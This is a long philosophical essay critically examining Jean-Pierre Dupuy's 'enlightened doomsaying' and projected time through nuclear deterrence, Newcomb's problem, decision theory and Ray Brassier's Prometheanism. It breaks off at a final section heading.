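In *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984), the philosopher David Lewis agreed with Kavka that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. He argued that forming the intention and carrying it out are different acts, done at different times, and that people can judge each separately. But he denied that real nuclear deterrence raises this paradox. After an attack, a president wouldn't know how much of the country was left, what the enemy still had in reserve, or whether a counterattack might save anyone. Retaliation might be useless slaughter, or it might be the only way to stop the war. Commanders can therefore intend to do only what would be right at the time. Lewis thought this was frightening enough to deter an enemy, who couldn't be sure what the commanders would do in anger.

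Strategists use the term existential deterrence for a related view, that nuclear weapons deter simply because they exist, whatever their owners say or plan. VQR quotes Bernard Brodie, one of the first theorists of nuclear strategy, as writing that deterrence works largely because of a lurking fear that it might fail, and that in such circumstances "one does not tempt fate". This idea is very close to Dupuy's epsilon.

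Dupuy thinks that only existential deterrence can make nuclear deterrence rational, and that existential deterrence requires a future in which events happen necessarily. He quotes Lewis in support, though he says he departs from Lewis's metaphysics. But Lewis's explanation also works in occurring time. A leader who thinks "they might retaliate, and I can't rule it out" has a strong reason not to attack. He fears one possible future, and he can fear it even if the war never happens.

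Dupuy also concludes that merely having nuclear weapons is an abomination. He reasons that if there is no gap between the possible and the actual, a country that can kill a billion people has "as it were" already killed them. His own theory seems to undermine this. South Africa built six nuclear weapons and later dismantled them without using any. In projected time, a South African nuclear war was therefore never possible, and the country killed nobody even "as it were". The risk that nuclear weapons will be used is a better argument against having them than the claim that having them is the same as using them.

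### More than eighty years without a nuclear war

The historical record doesn't settle whether Dupuy is right about deterrence. He cites Thomas Schelling's 2005 Nobel lecture, in which Schelling said that the most spectacular event of the previous half century was one that did not occur. Schelling also recalled that in 1960 the novelist C. P. Snow had called nuclear war within a decade a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers drastically reduced their arsenals. Dupuy sees a paradox of necessity and indeterminacy in this. But the powers instead kept building weapons through the 1960s without a nuclear war, so the simplest conclusion is that Snow was wrong.

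Dupuy also considers luck as an explanation for the long peace, since historians have documented many near misses. He compares it to a coin toss and says it is reasonable to suppose that the coin will one day come up tails, partly because it should have done so long ago. That reason is the gambler's fallacy. If the yearly risk is constant, a long peace doesn't make war more likely next year. It is even some evidence, if nobody knows the risk, that the risk is lower than people feared.

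He also doubts that deterrence is the main reason for the peace, because countries have seldom practised it in its pure form. Armed forces don't like to give up defending their country, and neither Washington nor Moscow has ever ruled out striking first. But Bryar reports Dupuy as saying that the indeterminacy of a necessary future is what has made deterrence work since 1945. These claims are hard to combine, because if countries have mostly not relied on deterrence, the years without nuclear war can't show that epsilon makes it work.

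The method can also be dangerous in a nuclear crisis. Dupuy says that in the nuclear age people have to treat every alert from an early-warning system as true, whether it is or not, and calls this an essential feature of his theory. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, and he was right. Had he and his superiors treated it as true, they might have started a nuclear war. Dupuy wants people to assume the worst so that they will prevent it, but in a crisis, a commander who assumes an attack is certain has a reason to launch first. Dupuy himself calls this "retaliation in advance".

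### How easily alarmed would people have to be?

Epsilon is the most promising of the three ways out, since it neither makes a false prophecy true nor gives up on averting the disaster. Dupuy gives no equation for it, but one can test it by treating it as a reaction function like the flood forecaster's. This reconstruction and its numbers are not Dupuy's.

Suppose that when the forecaster announces no risk of a flood, nobody prepares and the true risk is 90 percent. When he announces any risk above zero, people do everything they can, and the true risk falls to 1 percent, because no effort can rule out every accident. An announcement of zero is therefore wrong, and so is an announcement of 50 or 100 percent. Only an announcement of 1 percent is still true after people react to it, so epsilon, here 1 percent, is the only fixed point.

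This also confirms Dupuy's discontinuity. If people could remove the risk completely, announcing a risk of zero would produce a risk of 90 percent and announcing any other risk would produce a risk of zero, so no forecast would be correct. If some risk is left over, whether 1 percent or one in a million, exactly one forecast is correct. The discontinuity comes from the assumption that people go from doing nothing to doing everything as soon as the announced risk is above zero, not from quantum mechanics.

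That assumption is very strong. Suppose people act only when the announced risk is at least 10 percent. Announcing any smaller risk, such as 1 percent, then leaves them idle and the actual risk at 90 percent, while announcing 10 percent or more cuts it to 1 percent, so every forecast is wrong. The solution works only if an announced risk of epsilon is enough to make people act fully, so the further their efforts can reduce the risk, the more easily alarmed they have to be. If they instead react gradually, so that the risk falls steadily from 90 percent to 1 percent as the announced risk rises from zero to certainty, the correct forecast is about 48 percent, much too high to count as a small chance of catastrophe.

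Dupuy himself says that people fail to act on disasters they have every reason to expect, so it is odd to rely on them to respond to a 1 percent risk of disaster as if the disaster were certain.

His best reply is that the diagnosis describes people who think in occurring time. They ignore a probable disaster because they regard it as merely possible, and raising its probability wouldn't change that. If they saw the disaster as actual, already fixed in the future, its probability would no longer matter much to them. In *The War That Must Not Occur* Dupuy says that probability has no validity here, and tells people to concentrate on the worst outcome however small the "degree of its future necessity". On this view, adopting projected time changes the reaction function itself.

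The reply is consistent, but it assumes a lot. The fixed future also contains the safe outcome, with a weight of 99 percent against 1 percent for the accident. Someone who is reassured in occurring time by the branch where the flood never comes can be just as reassured in projected time by that 99 percent. Dupuy can tell him to look only at the worst outcome, but that is close to Jonas's rule of giving priority to the prophecy of doom, which people can follow without changing their view of time.

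The reply is most plausible for nuclear weapons, where a few leaders control the arsenals and know that one mistake could kill millions. They may well treat any real chance of war as intolerable. Preventing a climate catastrophe would require a great many people to feel the same alarm over many decades, though most of them could never cause or stop it alone.

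## Do the arguments hold up in decision theory?

Dupuy's theory of time grew out of Newcomb's problem, which decision theorists have argued about since the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to them in 1969. Few of them seem to have answered Dupuy in print. The people who have worked most on his theory of choice, above all Fourny, are sympathetic to it. In *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality On Symmetric Games* (2017), Fourny thanks the economist Bernard Walliser and the philosopher Alexei Grinbaum, who has worked with Dupuy, for "motivating and challenging discussions", so some criticism has probably been made only in conversation. The commentators that *Diabolical Diagramming* lists, such as Slavoj Žižek and Benoît Pelopidas, write mainly about politics and catastrophe. Pelopidas objects that people would have to live through a terrible catastrophe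 before they were wary enough of the next one.

The closest thing to an independent check is the work of the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass. Like Dupuy, they drop the assumption that a player can change her plan while everyone else's plans stay the same. Fourny reports that their solutions often coincide with his, though not always. This makes Dupuy's starting point less eccentric than it sounds, but it doesn't test his claims about time. Testing those requires arguments that philosophers made against other positions, such as fatalism, taking one box in Newcomb's problem, and believing things because the beliefs are useful.

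### If the future is fixed, why bother?

If you are ill and fated to recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor. If you are fated not to recover, a doctor can't help. Either way, calling one is pointless. The Greeks called this the Idle Argument, because anyone who accepted it would do nothing. Cicero reports it in *On Fate*, along with a reply from the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, who himself believed in fate.

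Chrysippus said that some events are fated together. If the wrestler Milo is going to wrestle at Olympia, it doesn't follow that he will wrestle whether or not he has an opponent. Likewise, your recovery may be fated along with the doctor's visit that brings it about, in which case it is false that you will recover whether or not you see a doctor.

Dupuy can say the same, since in his loop people produce the future they anticipate. The game theory of Fourny and colleagues has the same link, since it accepts only outcomes that the players' own moves would bring about. Fourny (2019) adds that assuming perfectly predictable people does not make the theory trivial, because somebody still has to find a future that would still come about once predicted.

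But Dupuy claims, in discussing Oedipus, that the future would have been the same whatever people did, which is what Chrysippus denied. If the flood would come whatever the town did, the Idle Argument is sound and the town should save its money. Dupuy would do best to drop this claim, which the game theory doesn't need. If Mary were going to cheat, Peter would have refused to deal with her, and the game would have ended differently.

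But this repair leaves the future fixed only in the sense that one particular future will happen. Many philosophers accept that and also believe that people prevent things. It's then unclear why a future fixed in this mild sense should frighten anyone more than an ordinary one does.

### Does the past depend on the choice?

In 1978 Allan Gibbard and William Harper separated two questions that earlier theorists had treated as one: how likely an outcome is, given the news that you have acted in a certain way, and how likely it would be if you acted that way. When the neighbours carry umbrellas it is probably raining, but carrying umbrellas wouldn't make it rain.

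Evidential decision theory uses the first question. In *Can you control the past?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes it as the view that, roughly, "you should choose the action you would be happiest to learn you had chosen." Causal decision theory uses the second question and counts only what an action would bring about. So in Newcomb's problem it says to take both boxes, because neither choice can change what is already in the opaque one.

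Dupuy holds a third position, which Fourny calls non-Nashian decision theory. Like causal theorists, Dupuy considers what would happen if a person acted in a certain way, but he holds that if the person had acted differently, the prediction would have been different too. With a perfect predictor, this gives the same advice as evidential theory, which is to take one box.

The two theories can give different advice in other cases. The statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a gene might cause both a taste for smoking and lung cancer. If he had been right, quitting would have been evidence that you lacked the gene, but it would not have protected you from cancer. A crude evidential theorist would have quit anyway. Dupuy (1994), in *Temps et rationalité*, described people who choose like this as giving themselves a power over the past and watching themselves from outside. He saw the same pattern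 in several habits that people call irrational, including spending more on a failing project because of what has already been spent. Under Dupuy's own theory, the smoker can say that her genes would have been the same if she had quit.

But then Dupuy needs a reason to treat the predictor differently from the gene, so he assumes that the predictor would have been right whatever the player did. Causal theorists such as David Lewis and James Joyce reject this assumption. On their view, a long run of correct predictions is excellent evidence about what is in the box, but if the player had chosen differently, the predictor would have been wrong. When one-boxers point out that they get rich, Joyce replies that the predictor gave them better boxes to choose from, and that they too could have had 1,000 dollars more by taking both.

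The physicists David Wolpert and Gregory Benford argue in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2010) that the two camps make incompatible assumptions. One-boxers assume the predictor controls how closely his forecast matches the choice, while two-boxers assume the player can choose independently of the forecast. This supports Dupuy's diagnosis that each camp reasons well from its own assumption. It gives less support to projected time, because the analysis contains no time variable and comes out the same even if the "predictor" sees the choice after the player has made it.

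Holding the past fixed also creates a less obvious problem. In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Adam Elga imagines someone who cares only about speaking the truth and is confident of a particular deterministic theory, on which the past and the laws of nature together settle everything she does. Asked whether the theory is true, she should surely say yes. Causal theorists also want her to take two boxes in Newcomb's problem. Elga builds on work by Arif Ahmed, who showed that many decision theories can't recommend both. If the past would have been the same whichever answer she gave, at least one answer would have required breaking a law, which would have made the theory false. If the laws are held fixed instead, the past has to vary with her choice, which is what one-boxers say.

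So a determinist can't dismiss Dupuy's varying past as absurd. But determinism may require her to accept only that particles were arranged slightly differently long ago. The prediction would have been different only if the predictor's forecast depended on those particles.

A prophet might seem to offer something stronger, which is news from the future. Nikk Effingham and Huw Price have argued that in some cases such news makes it rational to choose as evidential theorists do. Bourne and Caddick Bourne, in *The Absurdity of Rational Choice* (2024), find Effingham's and Price's arguments uncompelling. They point out that whichever way someone chooses in a Newcomb problem, following her theory may make her miss out on riches that people with another theory get. If real news from the future wouldn't settle which choice is rational, a forecast that Dupuy asks people to treat as such news won't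 either.

### Decisions that undermine themselves

Causal decision theory has a weakness that ought to interest Dupuy. Gibbard and Harper retold an old story about a man who meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says he is coming for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo and finds Death waiting there, because Death works from a book of predictions about where each person will be, and their appointment was always in Aleppo.

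If the book is right 99 percent of the time and the man thinks he is 90 percent likely to go to Aleppo, he should think Death is about 89 percent likely to be there, so Damascus looks much safer. But once he leans towards staying in Damascus, Aleppo looks safer. Whichever city he leans towards, he has evidence that he should choose the other.

Brian Skyrms, Frank Arntzenius and Joyce have worked on how a causal theorist could deliberate in this problem. The man keeps adjusting how likely he thinks he is to go to each town until neither looks better, which here happens when the chances are even. He will still almost certainly die. An evidential theorist notices this at the start, stays at home and saves the price of the camel. Dupuy's player also stays, since he believes that Death would have been in the other town if he had gone there. On this problem, projected time gives steadier advice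 than causal theory, and many people find it better.

This holds only while the man doesn't know what the book says. If Death reads him the entry, he can go to the other town and make the book wrong. To stay put after hearing "Damascus", he would have to reason that if he left, he would have heard something else. A doomsayer announces his prediction, so enlightened doomsaying asks people to use the one-boxer's reasoning where it is least convincing.

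Projected time also creates an instability of its own. When a council votes on a flood wall, a causal theorist has the same reason to support it however the vote seems likely to go, because the wall would remove a risk. A councillor who thinks in projected time is supposed to act from dread of the future that is coming, so the surer she becomes that the council will build the wall, the less she has to dread and the weaker her reason to vote for it. Dupuy needs epsilon to keep her voting for the wall.

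### What does the predicting?

The choice in Newcomb's problem is strange because a predictor has forecast it and filled the boxes accordingly. Climate change involves no such predictor. Warming depends on what people emit, and the atmosphere doesn't respond to expectations about emissions. A single government that controlled all the world's emissions would face an ordinary causal problem, and causal, evidential and Dupuy-style theorists would all tell it to cut emissions whenever the harm avoided exceeds the cost. The same is true of most technologies. A dam doesn't hold better because engineers will inspect it next year, unless the prospect of inspection changes how people build it today.

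Dupuy reasonably answers that the predictors are other people. Nuclear powers study each other constantly, investors bet on what governments will do, and each country's climate policy depends partly on what it expects from the rest. Fourny also suggests that if people delegate their decisions to programs that can read one another's code, those programs would meet his assumptions better than people do.

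This gives the theory a narrower scope than Dupuy wants. It would then apply to how people (or programs) deal with one another when a disaster threatens, and the disaster would be an ordinary consequence of what they do. Even there, the theorem about perfect prediction equilibrium excludes chance moves, and epsilon is a chance move.

How much this matters depends on where the chance comes in. In Peter and Mary's assurance game, suppose that when Mary keeps her bargain there is a 1 percent chance of a flood, which would give each of them a payoff of −50. The players can replace the honest outcome, worth 1 to each, with its average, 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 50 = 0.49. Peter still trusts Mary, because he would get 0 by refusing. If the flood's payoff is −200, the average is −1.01 and he refuses.

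So chance at the very end of a game does little harm, though it requires some changes to the theory. The original proof needs only the order of each player's preferences, but averaging requires their strength too. The players also now foresee a gamble instead of a single outcome. If the accident can happen in the middle, before someone's next move, the players have to foresee what everyone would do both if it happens and if it doesn't. That creates a fork, which projected time was supposed to avoid. A theory of perfect prediction with chance moves may well be possible, but it would look much more like occurring time.

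### Believing because it pays

In 1983 Gregory Kavka described an eccentric billionaire who offers you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make you very ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner checks your intention at midnight, and if you have it, the money is in your account by morning, whether or not you later drink. Most people would accept a day of illness for a million dollars. But by the afternoon you will either have the money or not, so although it gives you a reason to intend to drink, it gives you no reason to drink. You know this at midnight, so you can't sincerely form the intention.

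Beliefs have the same problem. A reward for believing that Paris is in Spain wouldn't be evidence that it is. Dupuy recommends projected time because it is useful, but its usefulness, like the billionaire's reward, is a reason to want the belief and doesn't make it more likely to be true.

Some philosophers think that benefits can justify belief. William James's example was a climber who can escape only by a dangerous leap and who will make it only if he is confident. If confidence raises his chance of landing safely from 40 percent to 90, then once he is confident, the evidence supports his belief. This is a good case for useful belief because the belief is self-fulfilling. A useful belief in doom instead makes the disaster less likely. In the flooding town, an announcement of certain disaster cuts the risk to 10 percent if everyone believes it. A believer who understands this has strong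 evidence that her belief is false, and the evidence gets stronger the better the method works.

In *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn argues that drinking the toxin may be rational after all. He thinks decision theorists have left a gap in their causal picture, and that an agent should also reflect on her own way of deciding, which the scanner is responding to. Someone who intends to drink and then does is sincere, consistent and nearly a million dollars better off. Dupuy can't borrow this solution, because a town that believed a flood was certain and acted just as consistently would let itself drown.

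Dupuy might say that he never asked for belief in the full sense. In 2003 he described his method as reasoning *as if* a possible catastrophe were necessary, and people often reason from premises they don't believe. An engineer designs a bridge for a storm she doubts will come, and a lawyer argues from a client's innocence without being convinced of it. Adopting a premise needs no evidence that it is true, so the billionaire's problem disappears. But Dupuy wanted projected time to overcome disbelief, and an assumption adopted for planning doesn't do that.

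### One box without a fixed future

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares described functional decision theory. On this theory, an agent should think of her decision as the output of a procedure, and choose the output that would make things go best wherever that procedure runs. The same procedure can give matching outputs in two places without either output causing the other, just as two identical calculators, one in Ankara and one in New York, both show 56 when somebody enters 7 × 8.

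In Newcomb's problem the predictor is good because he has, in effect, run a model of the player's decision procedure. If the procedure outputs "one box", the model did too, and the opaque box contains the million. If it outputs "both", the opaque box is empty. So she takes one box. This requires only the ordinary belief that the predictor modelled her yesterday, not a belief that the future is fixed or that taking both boxes is impossible. By the same reasoning, the man in Damascus should stay at home, and someone facing Kavka's billionaire should drink the toxin if the scanner works by modelling how she will decide.

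It also makes a distinction that Dupuy has trouble making. An agent's choice and the prediction are linked when somebody has modelled her or reasons as she does. Neither Fisher's gene nor the weather runs her decision procedure. This is a reason to think one-boxing shouldn't transfer to the climate itself, though it might transfer to the many people who affect the climate.

Suppose a thousand households can each pay 100 euros towards flood defences, and each payment prevents 1,000 euros of damage, spread evenly across the households. A selfish causal decision theorist doesn't pay, because she would spend 100 euros to save herself one. If she follows functional decision theory instead, and thinks a fraction f of the households will reason just as she does, she compares the 1,000f euros that their payments would save her with the 100 she would spend, and pays whenever f is above 10 percent.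 This addresses an obstacle that Dupuy's diagnosis leaves out, which is that someone can fully believe the forecast and still do nothing because her share is too small to matter. But real households aren't copies of each other, and nobody knows how large f is for them.

Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, an edited version of his referee's report on the paper by Yudkowsky and Soares, calls some of the theory's advice insane. Suppose you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer one dollar, once, and nobody will ever be in a position to blackmail you again. According to functional decision theory, you should not pay, because blackmailers tend to leave alone the kind of person who refuses. Schwarz answers that you are already being blackmailed, so avoiding blackmail is no longer an option. The same objection applies to Dupuy's advice to Mary, whom Peter has already trusted.

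Schwarz's more technical objection is that the agent has to suppose a mathematical falsehood, like 7 × 8 = 57, and nobody has a good account of what would follow from it. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves treat this as the main open question. Schwarz also thinks people can cooperate for a more ordinary reason, which is that they care about each other. Under standard causal decision theory, two prisoners who each care about the other's sentence as much as their own will keep quiet.

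Dupuy and his colleagues are ahead in one respect, because they have a complete procedure for a definite class of games, while functional theory still lacks a settled way to calculate its central quantity. But their procedure only needs players who believe that they foresee one another, and doesn't depend on what time is like. Fourny quotes Dupuy's rule for the moral side of the procedure, which is never to do something you couldn't have done if others had foreseen it. Mary can follow that rule as a matter of honesty, the way people keep promises to the dead, without taking a view on whether unrealised futures are possible.

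The remaining use for projected time is overcoming disbelief. None of these decision theories addresses this, since they all take the agent's beliefs as given and derive a choice from them. Whether picturing a disaster as settled changes what people believe and do is a psychological question, which Dupuy's arguments about Newcomb's problem don't help answer.

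## What is Brassier's quarrel with Dupuy, and does it touch the method?

A forecast of disaster can move people only if they agree that the predicted event would be a disaster. Dupuy mostly writes about events that nobody wants, such as floods and nuclear war. But the threats he lists in his Stanford profile also include human genome editing, which some people look forward to. The philosopher Ray Brassier disagrees with him about technologies of this kind in *Prometheanism and its Critics* (2014).

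The chapter appeared in *#Accelerate*, an anthology on accelerationism, a loose movement whose left wing wants to take over the technology capitalism has produced and develop it further. Brassier responds to Dupuy's paper "Some Pitfalls in the Philosophical Foundations of Nanoethics" (2007). They disagree about whether humans should accept limits on remaking themselves.

### The given and the made

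In 2002 the US National Science Foundation published a report whose contributors expected nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science to converge and transform human abilities. Bioethicists who discuss such plans often ask whether they would change human nature. Dupuy, following Hannah Arendt, thinks nobody can answer that question. Arendt wrote that if humans have a nature, only a god could know it, because defining our own essence would be like jumping over our own shadows.

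Arendt wrote instead about the human condition, meaning everything that shapes human lives. Some of it is given, such as birth and death. People make the rest, such as cities and laws, which then shape them as much as the climate does. Dupuy concludes that people can largely shape what shapes them, as long as they respect "the fragile equilibrium between the given and the made". He accuses the promoters of the new technologies of wanting to leave nothing given.

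One of his examples is death. The inventor Ray Kurzweil regards disease and death at any age as problems for people to overcome. Dupuy answers by citing Ivan Illich, a Catholic critic of modern medicine with whom he once worked. Illich said that people will never eliminate pain, will certainly die, and should cultivate the arts of suffering and dying. Dupuy adds that traditional cultures helped people make sense of pain and death, and that nobody can make sense of something they only want to get rid of.

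His other example is birth. In 1956 Günther Anders, who also retold the story of Noah, described "Promethean shame", the embarrassment people feel at having been born rather than manufactured. The first volume of the book containing this description recently appeared in English as *The Obsolescence of the Human*, according to Against the Current (2026).

Dupuy's most interesting argument is about scientists who want to redesign the mind. They first have to treat it as a machine. As engineers, they then stand above nature and decide what a mind should be. But they have minds too, so by their own account a blind mechanism produces their decisions, and it is unclear what entitles them to choose for everyone else.

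He ends with a medieval Jewish tale that the biophysicist Henri Atlan told him. The prophet Jeremiah masters the laws of creation and makes an artificial man, a golem. The golem complains that people who meet a stranger in the street will no longer know whether God or Jeremiah made him. It tells Jeremiah how to unmake it, and he does. Jeremiah concludes that people should pursue the knowledge needed to create a human being but not use it.

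### Brassier's answer

Brassier defends what Dupuy attacks and calls it Prometheanism, after the figure in Greek myth who stole fire from the gods. He defines it as the view that we have no reason to assume in advance any limit on what people can achieve or how far they can remake themselves and the world. He wants to revive a project he finds in Marx, reorganising human life on a more rational basis. He doesn't side with the National Science Foundation's report, whose advocates he calls champions of neoliberal capitalism.

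Brassier asks how anyone would know that they had upset the balance between the given and the made. The only clear test he finds is Illich's, which is to accept birth, suffering and death as constants. But medicine has abolished much suffering that once seemed unavoidable. In 1840 the pain of surgery seemed inescapable, but within a decade surgeons had ether. Anyone who tells people to accept inevitable suffering has to say which kinds of suffering are inevitable, and how much.

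Dupuy also says that people who escaped mortality would lose something "infinitely precious", because coping with mortality gives life meaning. Brassier replies that although people have so far found meaning only as mortals, it doesn't follow that only mortals can find it. He also thinks people should be very wary of anyone who tells them that their suffering means something.

Brassier is right about the logic. Dupuy could still predict that people who lived much longer would find less meaning in courage or in having children. But that would be a forecast about a particular change. People could weigh it against the benefits, and it wouldn't justify ruling the change out in advance.

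Brassier's deepest objection is that the balance is a religious idea. He traces it through Arendt to her teacher Martin Heidegger, who held that people can't study human existence as they study objects. Brassier argues that the golem's complaint assumes someone gave every kind of being its proper place. If nobody did, the world is "simply there", and the disorder people bring into it is no more objectionable than the disorder it already contains.

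This is a little unfair to the golem, who does give a reason. People would no longer be able to tell whom they were dealing with. That might be a harm even in a world without God, but someone would still have to explain why it matters who made a stranger who is human in every other way.

Brassier answers the worry about the mind with an account of reason taken from Kant. In this account, reasoning means following rules, and people can bind themselves by rules and revise them even if people are the product of purely physical processes. An accountant's brain obeys the laws of physics, and her sums can still be wrong. So explaining how a mind works doesn't abolish the standards by which people judge it. Brassier offers this as a sketch, and he doesn't answer Dupuy's question about which rules people should follow when they redesign themselves.

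### What Dupuy can say back

Dupuy could fairly complain that Brassier makes him sound more pious than he is. In the 2007 paper he denies that the ethical problem is the breaking of a taboo guaranteed by nature or the sacred, because he thinks religion and science have together removed any such foundation. He worries that a free society still needs a principle for limiting itself, and he recalls that Rousseau and Kant defined freedom as obeying a law one gives oneself, which is close to Brassier's idea of reason.

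On this reading, both philosophers think people have to set their own limits, and Dupuy doubts that they can once nothing outside them remains. But the same paper says that modern people lost "all sense of limits" when they replaced the sacred with reason and science. Brassier is attacking something Dupuy wrote, though Dupuy also wrote things that contradict it.

Some balances also have nothing to do with religion, such as the thresholds past which ecosystems collapse. Brassier's argument that no natural order deserves respect for its own sake doesn't make those thresholds less dangerous. People have good reason to be careful with systems they understand poorly and could not restore, including their own genes. This would justify much of the caution Dupuy wants. But people could relax that caution as they learned more, and he seems to want some of it to be permanent.

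Dupuy tells another story that Brassier doesn't discuss. A husband and wife survived separate concentration camps and found each other in Vienna, but within months she died of an illness she had caught in the camp. The psychiatrist Viktor Frankl asked the husband whether he would want a woman exactly like his wife, with all her memories. The man said no and began a new life. Dupuy concludes that people don't love a list of characteristics.

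This suggests a secular reason to count some transformations as catastrophes. If designed successors replaced everyone now alive and had every quality people value in humanity, none of those qualities would be lost, but people attached to particular human beings would still see an enormous loss. The story is not an argument against improving the lives of people who already exist, which is most of what Brassier wants to defend.

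Gyrus, in *On Ray Brassier and Prometheanism*, raises a different difficulty in response to a 2013 talk Brassier gave on the same subject. Brassier quoted the novelist J. G. Ballard's remark that all progress is savage and violent, and added that some savageries are better than others. Gyrus asks why suffering for the sake of progress should be acceptable if suffering for the sake of meaning is not. Brassier could reply that progress can reduce suffering, whereas finding meaning in suffering doesn't reduce it. But he would need a way to tell progress from other change, and the chapter doesn't supply one.

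The related Prometheanism of the philosopher Reza Negarestani also has critics. O'Sullivan, in *Accelerationism, Prometheanism and Mythotechnesis*, objects that there is more to human beings than reason, even if reason may exceed them, so a project of remaking people by reason alone leaves out feeling and art. This objection helps Dupuy only up to a point, because O'Sullivan wants people to use more kinds of making, not to restore a border between the given and the made.

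It is also unclear who would do the remaking. A critic writing for the Stanford Humanities Center thought the accelerationists' talk of mastering society and its environment could pass for Silicon Valley start-up copy. Brassier hopes that people will decide collectively, but denying that there are limits doesn't make that happen.

### How much of the method survives

Brassier doesn't discuss enlightened doomsaying or projected time in the chapter. He opens by asking what people should do with time and whether they should abandon the future, but he is addressing those who have given up on the Enlightenment. When he describes past, present and future as shaping one another, he is explaining Heidegger. So he doesn't critique the method, and one can only infer what his arguments would imply for it.

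Brassier's objections would leave the method's logic of prediction intact. A flood forecast that stays true after the townspeople react to it is correct whether or not they hold anything sacred, and they don't need a theory of the given to want to avoid drowning. Dupuy's best real example of projected time, French economic planning, was rather Promethean, since the planners set out to remake an economy.

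The choice of which events to treat as catastrophes is more vulnerable to Brassier's objection than the method is. Brassier and Dupuy both regard nuclear war as a disaster. But if geneticists found a way to extend life to 300 years, a follower of Illich might mourn this in advance, as Noah mourned his neighbours, while Brassier might welcome it. Calculating fixed points can't settle who is right. A doomsayer who wants people to dread long life needs a separate argument, and if Brassier is right, that argument can't rest on the balance between the given and the made.

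Looking back from the future doesn't help here. Survivors of a flood would condemn a council that had built no wall, because they would hate floods as much as people do now. But Dupuy himself argues in the 2007 paper, following the philosopher Karl Popper, that nobody can know their future values and new technologies will partly shape them. The National Science Foundation's report suggested that wholly new ethical principles might govern things like brain implants.

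People with implants might therefore look back with gratitude. The doomsayer could reply that their gratitude is part of the catastrophe, just as someone might dread becoming a contented slave. That dread is reasonable, but he would be judging the future by present values, and imagining how people will look back would add nothing.

Dupuy's hostility to Prometheanism also affects which remedies he trusts. He opens *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future* by blaming the "spirit of Promethean humanism" for both the modern world's dynamism and the danger it is in. He fears that once people think it is up to them to save the world, pride and panic will drive them towards catastrophe with new energy.

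Suppose scientists forecast disastrous warming. Some people might respond by burning less fuel, and others by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to dim the sun. Dupuy would presumably see the second response as a product of the same attitude that caused the problem. But the logic of the prophecy doesn't favour either response, since both are attempts to make the forecast false. The reasons to prefer cutting emissions are practical, such as the side effects of dimming the sun and the need to keep spraying for as long as the warming gases remain.

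The warning against pride also fits poorly with a method that works only if people believe their actions matter. Noah's neighbours, for example, respond to him by building a ship. And the warning could backfire, because if Dupuy is right that communities deny a danger when the only solution is to give up progress, a doomsayer who distrusts ambitious solutions will convince fewer people than one who welcomes them.

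Brassier might object more directly to the use of fear. Patricia Reed, another contributor to *#Accelerate*, credits him with the view that an emancipatory project has to overcome fear first. She criticises the accelerationist manifesto for starting from the threat of cataclysm, which she compares to a technique of religious scripture. Dupuy and Jonas, by contrast, want people to feel more dread. *Glancing back at Prometheus*, a paper sympathetic to Brassier, recommends a middle position, a "meaningful trepidation" that is closer to care than to fear.

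Brassier has also written about the future as if it were past. Gyrus quotes the end of his book *Nihil Unbound* (2007), where he says that the philosopher "must also recognize that he or she is already dead", because the universe will eventually collapse into nothing. He sounds like Noah in the city, but nobody can avert the end of the universe, so Brassier can treat it as fixed without any paradox. Dupuy's difficulties arise because he speaks in the same way about disasters that people can still stop.

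### Foresight as a call to do more

In *Cosmic Fichteanism vs Cosmic Sadism*, Moynihan draws almost the opposite lesson from predictions of doom. He argues that for most of Western history people could not properly conceive of human extinction, because philosophers assumed that nature eventually realises every possibility, so a lost species would return. In the 1680s Bernard de Fontenelle wrote that no species could "totally perish", and Denis Diderot later expected that if humans died out, they would reappear after hundreds of millions of years.

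According to Moynihan, people could grasp extinction as a permanent loss only after they stopped believing that the universe guarantees anything of value. They had to see that values exist because thinking beings hold themselves to standards, and that such beings might disappear for good. So he regards the ability to predict extinction as an achievement of reason.

He thinks this achievement also calls for more mastery. The German philosopher Johann Gottlieb Fichte, writing around 1800, taught that people discover their vocation by running into obstacles. Moynihan applies this to danger, arguing that each new hazard people recognise forces them to correct their picture of the world and act on a larger scale. Extinction is the largest hazard. Since nobody has found signs of other civilisations, there may be nothing to replace human intelligence if it is lost. He concludes that people have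 a "Kardashev-scale vocation", named after a scale that ranks civilisations by how much energy they use.

This conclusion fits some dangers better than others. Stopping an asteroid takes better telescopes and rockets, but nuclear weapons exist because people mastered the atom, and the obvious way to reduce that danger is to have fewer of them. Dupuy is concerned with catastrophes of which humans are "the sole cause", where more power can mean more danger. Moynihan could answer that dismantling weapons also takes foresight and self-control. But then the vocation he describes includes the self-limitation that Dupuy asked for, and the call to act on ever larger scales gives no way to decide when to stop.

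Moynihan mainly targets writers who celebrate catastrophe, from the Marquis de Sade to the contemporary philosopher Nick Land. Dupuy isn't one of them, but one of Moynihan's arguments threatens projected time more than anything in Brassier's chapter. Dupuy shares their assumption that every possibility is eventually realised. Moynihan objects that this assumption destroys the difference between what people do and what they ought to do, because people often ought to do things they never do. A town that ignored its flood forecasts ought to have built a wall, but in projected time the survivors can't say so, because they can't even say that the town might have built one.

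Dupuy could reply that the council can still hear "you ought to build a wall" before the flood, while there is time to build one. This reply saves the advice, but it doesn't justify blaming the council after the flood for not building the wall. That matters because Dupuy's method asks people to act now so that their descendants will have no reason to reproach them.

Dupuy and Moynihan also disagree about what extinction would do to the past. Dupuy says that if human history ends, it loses its meaning in retrospect, and Noah tells the crowd that after the flood everything that is "will never have existed". For Moynihan, how much something matters doesn't depend on how long it lasts, so humanity's efforts will have mattered even if nobody is left to remember them. Moynihan's view is easier to believe, since a doctor who saved a child in 1950 still saved her even if humanity dies out in 2150.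 If people accept it, the doomsayer can appeal to the lives and projects that extinction would cut short, but can't claim that it would also undo the past.

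## Does treating disaster as certain make people act?

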